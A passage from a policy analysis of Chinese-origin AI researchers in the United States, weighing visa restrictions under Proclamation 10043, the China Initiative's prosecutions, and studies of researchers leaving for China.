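The pandemic affected some of the same students. Anyone planning to start an American doctorate in 2020 or 2021 faced closed consulates and very few flights, and many who stayed in China for that reason would have been publishing there by 2025. Ma mentioned the pandemic in 2024, but he and Yang did not include it in the two causes they named in 2026. Leaving it out probably overstates the importance of visas and jobs. If the pandemic caused much of the rise in retention, some of that rise may reverse as later students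 enter the sample.

On the figures Ma and Yang use, the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States fell from about 38 percent in 2022 to 25 percent in 2025. The share working in China rose from 57 to 69 percent, which leaves about 5 percent in all other countries in 2022 and 6 percent in 2025. If better jobs in China were the whole explanation, Chinese graduates should also have become less likely to work in countries such as Singapore or Britain. This is a rough comparison, but the decline was confined to the United States, as one would expect if US policy were part of the cause.

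This evidence is weak. In a sample the size of the 2019 one, 5 percent would be about 15 people. Singapore's universities have also become stronger, which would attract more Chinese graduates regardless of US policy. Still, the evidence gives some support to Ma's view that visas matter.

### The security case and a narrower rule

Ma's data measure what the United States gains from Chinese researchers, but not what it might lose if some of them pass on technology, which is the danger Proclamation 10043 is meant to prevent.

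The Trump administration's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) opens by describing a "wide-ranging and heavily resourced campaign" by China to acquire sensitive American technology, partly to modernise its army. It argues that the Chinese authorities use some students, mostly graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, to collect intellectual property, and that those with past ties to the army are especially open to pressure. The order therefore exempts undergraduates, who rarely work on anything sensitive.

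There is a reasonable argument for these restrictions. A consular officer can't discover an applicant's intentions in a short interview, but can see where the applicant studied and who paid for it. If one stolen design could do great harm, a government might accept turning away many innocent students to stop the few who might steal one.

The argument is weaker for academic AI research than for a field like missile guidance. NeurIPS papers are public, and a researcher in Beijing can read them without a visa. The most valuable secrets are in companies' unpublished work, and companies can restrict access to that without the government keeping students out of universities. Some of those students later work at the companies, so the risk isn't zero.

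Keeping researchers out also harms American security, because many of them will do the same work in China. Helen Toner of CSET, commenting on the 2025 revocations, said that anyone who wanted to help China beat the United States at AI would begin by disrupting the flow of top talent into the United States. The Quincy Institute argues that limits on Chinese students risk weakening the American talent system more than they harm China. An op-ed from the Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, cites CSET's finding that more than 50,000 Chinese visa holders with American doctorates in science and engineering stayed in the country over 25 years.

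The visa order could be narrowed rather than repealed. According to a Carnegie Endowment working paper, the Chinese government does engage in illicit technology transfer, but "overly broad" visa restrictions unduly affect many highly skilled Chinese graduate students. A narrower order could name the institutions it covers, limit them to those that work directly for the Chinese army, and give applicants a chance to answer the suspicion against them. An internship at Alibaba would then no longer be enough to deny someone a visa.

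Repealing the order would not end security screening either. Consular officers can refuse a visa under older law if they have reason to believe that an applicant is coming to take sensitive technology. But they would need grounds for suspecting that individual. Critics of the present test would consider this requirement an improvement, though advocates of the order would see it as a weakness.

Ma argues for repealing the order because American AI relies heavily on Chinese talent. That is a good reason to admit most of the people the order now excludes, but it doesn't show that the United States should admit all of them. A narrower rule would probably let in most of the researchers that repeal would, while still keeping out those with close ties to the Chinese military.

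## The China Initiative and the risk of driving researchers out

Visa rules decide who can come to the United States, but Chinese scientists who already work there, even those with green cards or US passports, may still leave if the government seems to suspect them as a group. Much of the fear of such suspicion goes back to the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022.

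### What the China Initiative did

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the programme in the autumn of 2018. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, writes that Sessions wanted to counter threats to universities and research institutions as well as to defence and intelligence.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) write in *Caught in the Crossfire* that the programme mainly pursued academics over "research integrity", most prominently for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. The government had some reason to care about disclosure, because Chinese state programmes recruit scientists who work abroad, and a funding agency can't judge a conflict of interest it doesn't know about. But leaving a Chinese post off a form is very different from passing on secrets, and Thorp saw very little evidence that trade secrets had reached China.

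By 2022 the government had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen of them, according to Xie and colleagues. The public radio station APR (2024) reports more than 70 prosecutions under the China Initiative as a whole, about 90 percent of them involving ethnically Chinese people. Only about a quarter of the defendants were found guilty, usually of much lesser charges.

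The case of Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, alarmed many researchers. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. A year later, prosecutors dropped all the charges.

The Justice Department announced the end of the programme on February 23, 2022, partly because of concern about ethnic bias, but it continued investigating. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* describes a broader strategy against threats from foreign states, and APR reports that the FBI still had more than 2,000 cases related to China.

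Republicans in Congress have repeatedly tried to revive the programme. In 2024 the House passed a bill to reinstate it, according to CAPAC, the caucus of Asian Pacific American members. In September 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a spending package with an instruction for the Justice Department to restore the programme's policies. Advancing Justice-AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* reports that Representative Tom Cole defended the instruction as necessary to counter Chinese technology theft. More than 1,000 academics signed a letter against it, according to AASF's *Community Victory*, and lawmakers removed it before the final vote in January 2026.

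Investigations may have increased anyway. In *'China Initiative 2.0'*, Seth (2026) quotes Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now in private practice, who saw a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Most had not led to charges. Fisher hears from people who need a lawyer, so his impression is poor evidence of how many researchers are under investigation, but it does suggest that the fear did not end with the programme.

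### Ma's argument about research freedom

Ma has made no known public statement on the China Initiative. He and Yang did not name it as a cause of more Chinese researchers staying at home, and Phoenix's summary of his *Washington Post* article doesn't mention it.

The closest he has come is a remark on Odd Lots in 2024, when the hosts asked whether American companies' computing power attracted researchers. Ma said it could, but that top researchers also want the freedom to pursue ideas they find interesting, and that the United States still seemed to have that culture "by default". He was partly relying on a survey from a Chinese social media site that he only half remembered, and he asked the hosts not to quote him on it. Earlier in the interview, without referring to the survey, he had said that top researchers want to do cutting-edge work in a dynamic industry and may choose China if it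 offers this.

The following is an inference from Ma's argument, which he did not apply to criminal investigations. If researchers come to the United States partly because nobody interferes with their work, a policy that makes it risky to write a paper with a former classmate in Beijing makes the country somewhat less attractive. American employers would have to compensate with higher pay or more computing power.

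The inference is stronger for professors than for people at companies. An engineer training language models at Google may never apply for a federal grant, and so could not make the kind of omission involved in most of the academic cases. An unhappy researcher also won't necessarily go to China, where the state restricts academic freedom in its own ways.

Sheehan and Zhuang describe Chinese researchers who felt that espionage accusations had cast doubt on their work. Some said US customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of people they knew.

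### Departures after 2018

The best-known evidence that suspicion drives researchers out is the published version of Xie and colleagues' study, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2023. According to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre, the team searched a database of more than 200 million scientific publications for authors with Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution. The team counted a departure if an author's later papers gave an address abroad.

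They found 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021. The last two rows of the table follow from the totals and percentages in the summary.

| | 2010 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists of Chinese descent leaving the US | 900 | 2,621 |
| Share going to mainland China or Hong Kong | 48% | 67% |
| Number going there | about 430 | about 1,760 |
| Number going elsewhere | about 470 | about 860 |

After the China Initiative began in 2018, departures rose by 75 percent, but they had already been rising for years, so the programme can't have caused all of the increase. If the 75 percent compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 people left in 2018, and departures had grown by 6 to 7 percent a year since 2010. At that rate, about 1,800 people would have left in 2021, roughly 800 fewer than did. At most, those 800 departures were due to changes after 2018, which include the pandemic and anti-Asian hostility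 as well as the investigations.

Departures to countries other than China also nearly doubled between 2010 and 2021. Better jobs in China can't explain that increase, but growth in the number of Chinese scientists in the United States could.

The study is a weak guide to AI in particular:

- Its data end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the hiring boom that followed.
- The 2022 draft puts computer science in the same category as engineering, so AI researchers can't be picked out.
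- More than 1,000 of those who left in 2021 were life scientists, who depend heavily on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the agency whose grants were at the centre of many investigations.
- A surname doesn't show where someone was born or educated. An American-born scientist called Chen counts, as does a doctoral student who publishes once at Berkeley and then takes a job in Shanghai.

The figures also show how many Chinese scientists leave, not what share of them do. In the 2022 draft, Xie and colleagues acknowledged that very few had returned to China compared with the number in the United States.

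Xie and colleagues measured fear more directly by surveying 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. They found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, but 89 percent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. They did the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to Gang Chen's case, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to reply. Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the programme's effect.

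Fear can harm research even if no researchers leave. In the same survey, 45 percent of respondents who had held federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more, and engineering and computer science faculty were among the most likely to want this. A separate study of the NIH investigations, *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, found that scientists who had previously worked with China published less in the life sciences after the investigations. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost their NIH funding for several years.

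### The AI researchers who stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang provide better evidence on AI. Of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in the 2019 sample, 87 were still at US institutions in December 2025, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for American companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs. So the group included many academics as well as people in industry, who have little need for federal grants.

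Sheehan and Zhuang say that around 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came for a doctorate have historically stayed long term. By comparison, 87 percent after six tense years looks fairly normal and is hard to reconcile with a mass departure. But the sample has only 100 people, so the margin of error is almost seven points. It also leaves out anyone who left in the first year of the China Initiative, and the follow-up came before the rise in investigations that Fisher described in 2026.

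The ten who went to China were unusually important. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, seems to have left for business reasons.

### Why this is compatible with Ma's figures

The rise in China's retention rate from 57 to 69 percent does not necessarily contradict Sheehan and Zhuang, who followed only people already in the United States. Ma and Yang's figure also covers young authors who had never left China.

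Suppose that 57 of 100 Chinese-educated authors work in China and the rest work abroad. If 39 new authors then join the conference from Chinese universities and nobody moves, the share working in China rises by 12 points to 69 percent (96 of 139), even though no researcher has left the United States.

Some researchers did leave, but probably too few to explain much of the rise in the share working in China. Ten departures in 100 over six years is about five in 100 over three. In the figures Ma and Yang use, about 38 percent of Chinese-origin researchers worked in the United States in 2022, so returns at that pace would have added about two points to the share working in China. The other ten points of the rise would have to come mainly from people who never moved to the United States or who went home soon after their studies.

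Suspicion may still have influenced that larger group. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 86 percent of respondents thought it was harder to recruit top international students than it had been five years earlier. A student in Beijing who reads about Gang Chen may decide not to apply to MIT, and would then appear in Ma's data as someone who stayed in China. Neither Ma's study nor Sheehan's can separate the effect of suspicion from the effect of visa rules.

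### The returnees of 2026

Several news stories in 2026 covered prominent scientists leaving for China. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) lists people from many fields, including a Nobel laureate and the creator of the first plant-identification app. In November, Sing Tao Daily's *頂尖華人科學家正在加速離開美國* (2026) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that more scientists of Chinese descent were leaving the United States because of funding cuts and security concerns.

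These cases show that well-established scientists are willing to move, but not how many do, because newspapers don't list the people who stay. Sing Tao Daily cites a rise to 1,409 scientists returning to China, but that figure covers 2004 to 2022 and doesn't measure returns in 2026.

It is also hard to know how many of the recent moves are related to suspicion of Chinese researchers. Fortune's *'I don't think here is our home anymore'* (2026) reports that foreign universities are recruiting US researchers with promises of stable funding and academic freedom. Cuts to research budgets affect scientists of every background, so a Chinese-born professor who loses a grant may leave for the same reason as an American-born colleague.

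### Does it matter if they leave?

In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argue that researchers' departures may harm the United States less than people fear. They call this view contrarian and give two kinds of evidence for it.

One study looked at a Chinese programme that offers young scientists abroad money to return. Those who accepted were typically in the top 15 percent of their peers by publications, while those who refused were in the top 10 percent. Another study found that the output of scientists who returned fell by 30 percent.

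Hannas and colleagues also cite evidence that China can benefit from scientists who stay abroad. Gao Huajian, a specialist in mechanics and materials, spent about 40 years outside China before joining Tsinghua in 2024. While abroad, he held posts at Chinese institutions, wrote papers with colleagues there and trained more than 20 researchers who returned to prominent careers in China. Hannas and colleagues conclude that much of what a returnee knows has probably already reached China.

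This usefully corrects the idea that every departure is a disaster, but it is less convincing for AI. Publications are a poor measure of a founder's importance, and Yang Zhilin matters because of Moonshot's models. An average is also of little use in a field where a few people can make a large difference. Gao is a single case, and Hannas and colleagues themselves say broader research is needed.

The argument about Gao is also the strongest security argument for watching research ties. If scientists can pass on useful knowledge while living in the United States, keeping them there doesn't remove the risk. In an interview with Peaple (2024), David Zweig, a social scientist who studies Chinese talent abroad, sharply criticised China's efforts to get scientists to share American technology, but he also criticised the China Initiative.

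Driving those scientists out has the same drawback as keeping students out, since they can do the same work in China. The Quincy Institute adds that openness to foreign talent is America's main advantage. Universities and funding agencies should still address undisclosed payments from a foreign government, but they can usually do so by asking for a correction or withdrawing a grant, leaving criminal charges for deliberate fraud or theft.

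Hannas and colleagues' own proposals are broadly similar. They want better pay and laboratories for Chinese scientists, faster citizenship for the best of them, clear rules on what they may share, and an end to prosecution for "marginal infractions".
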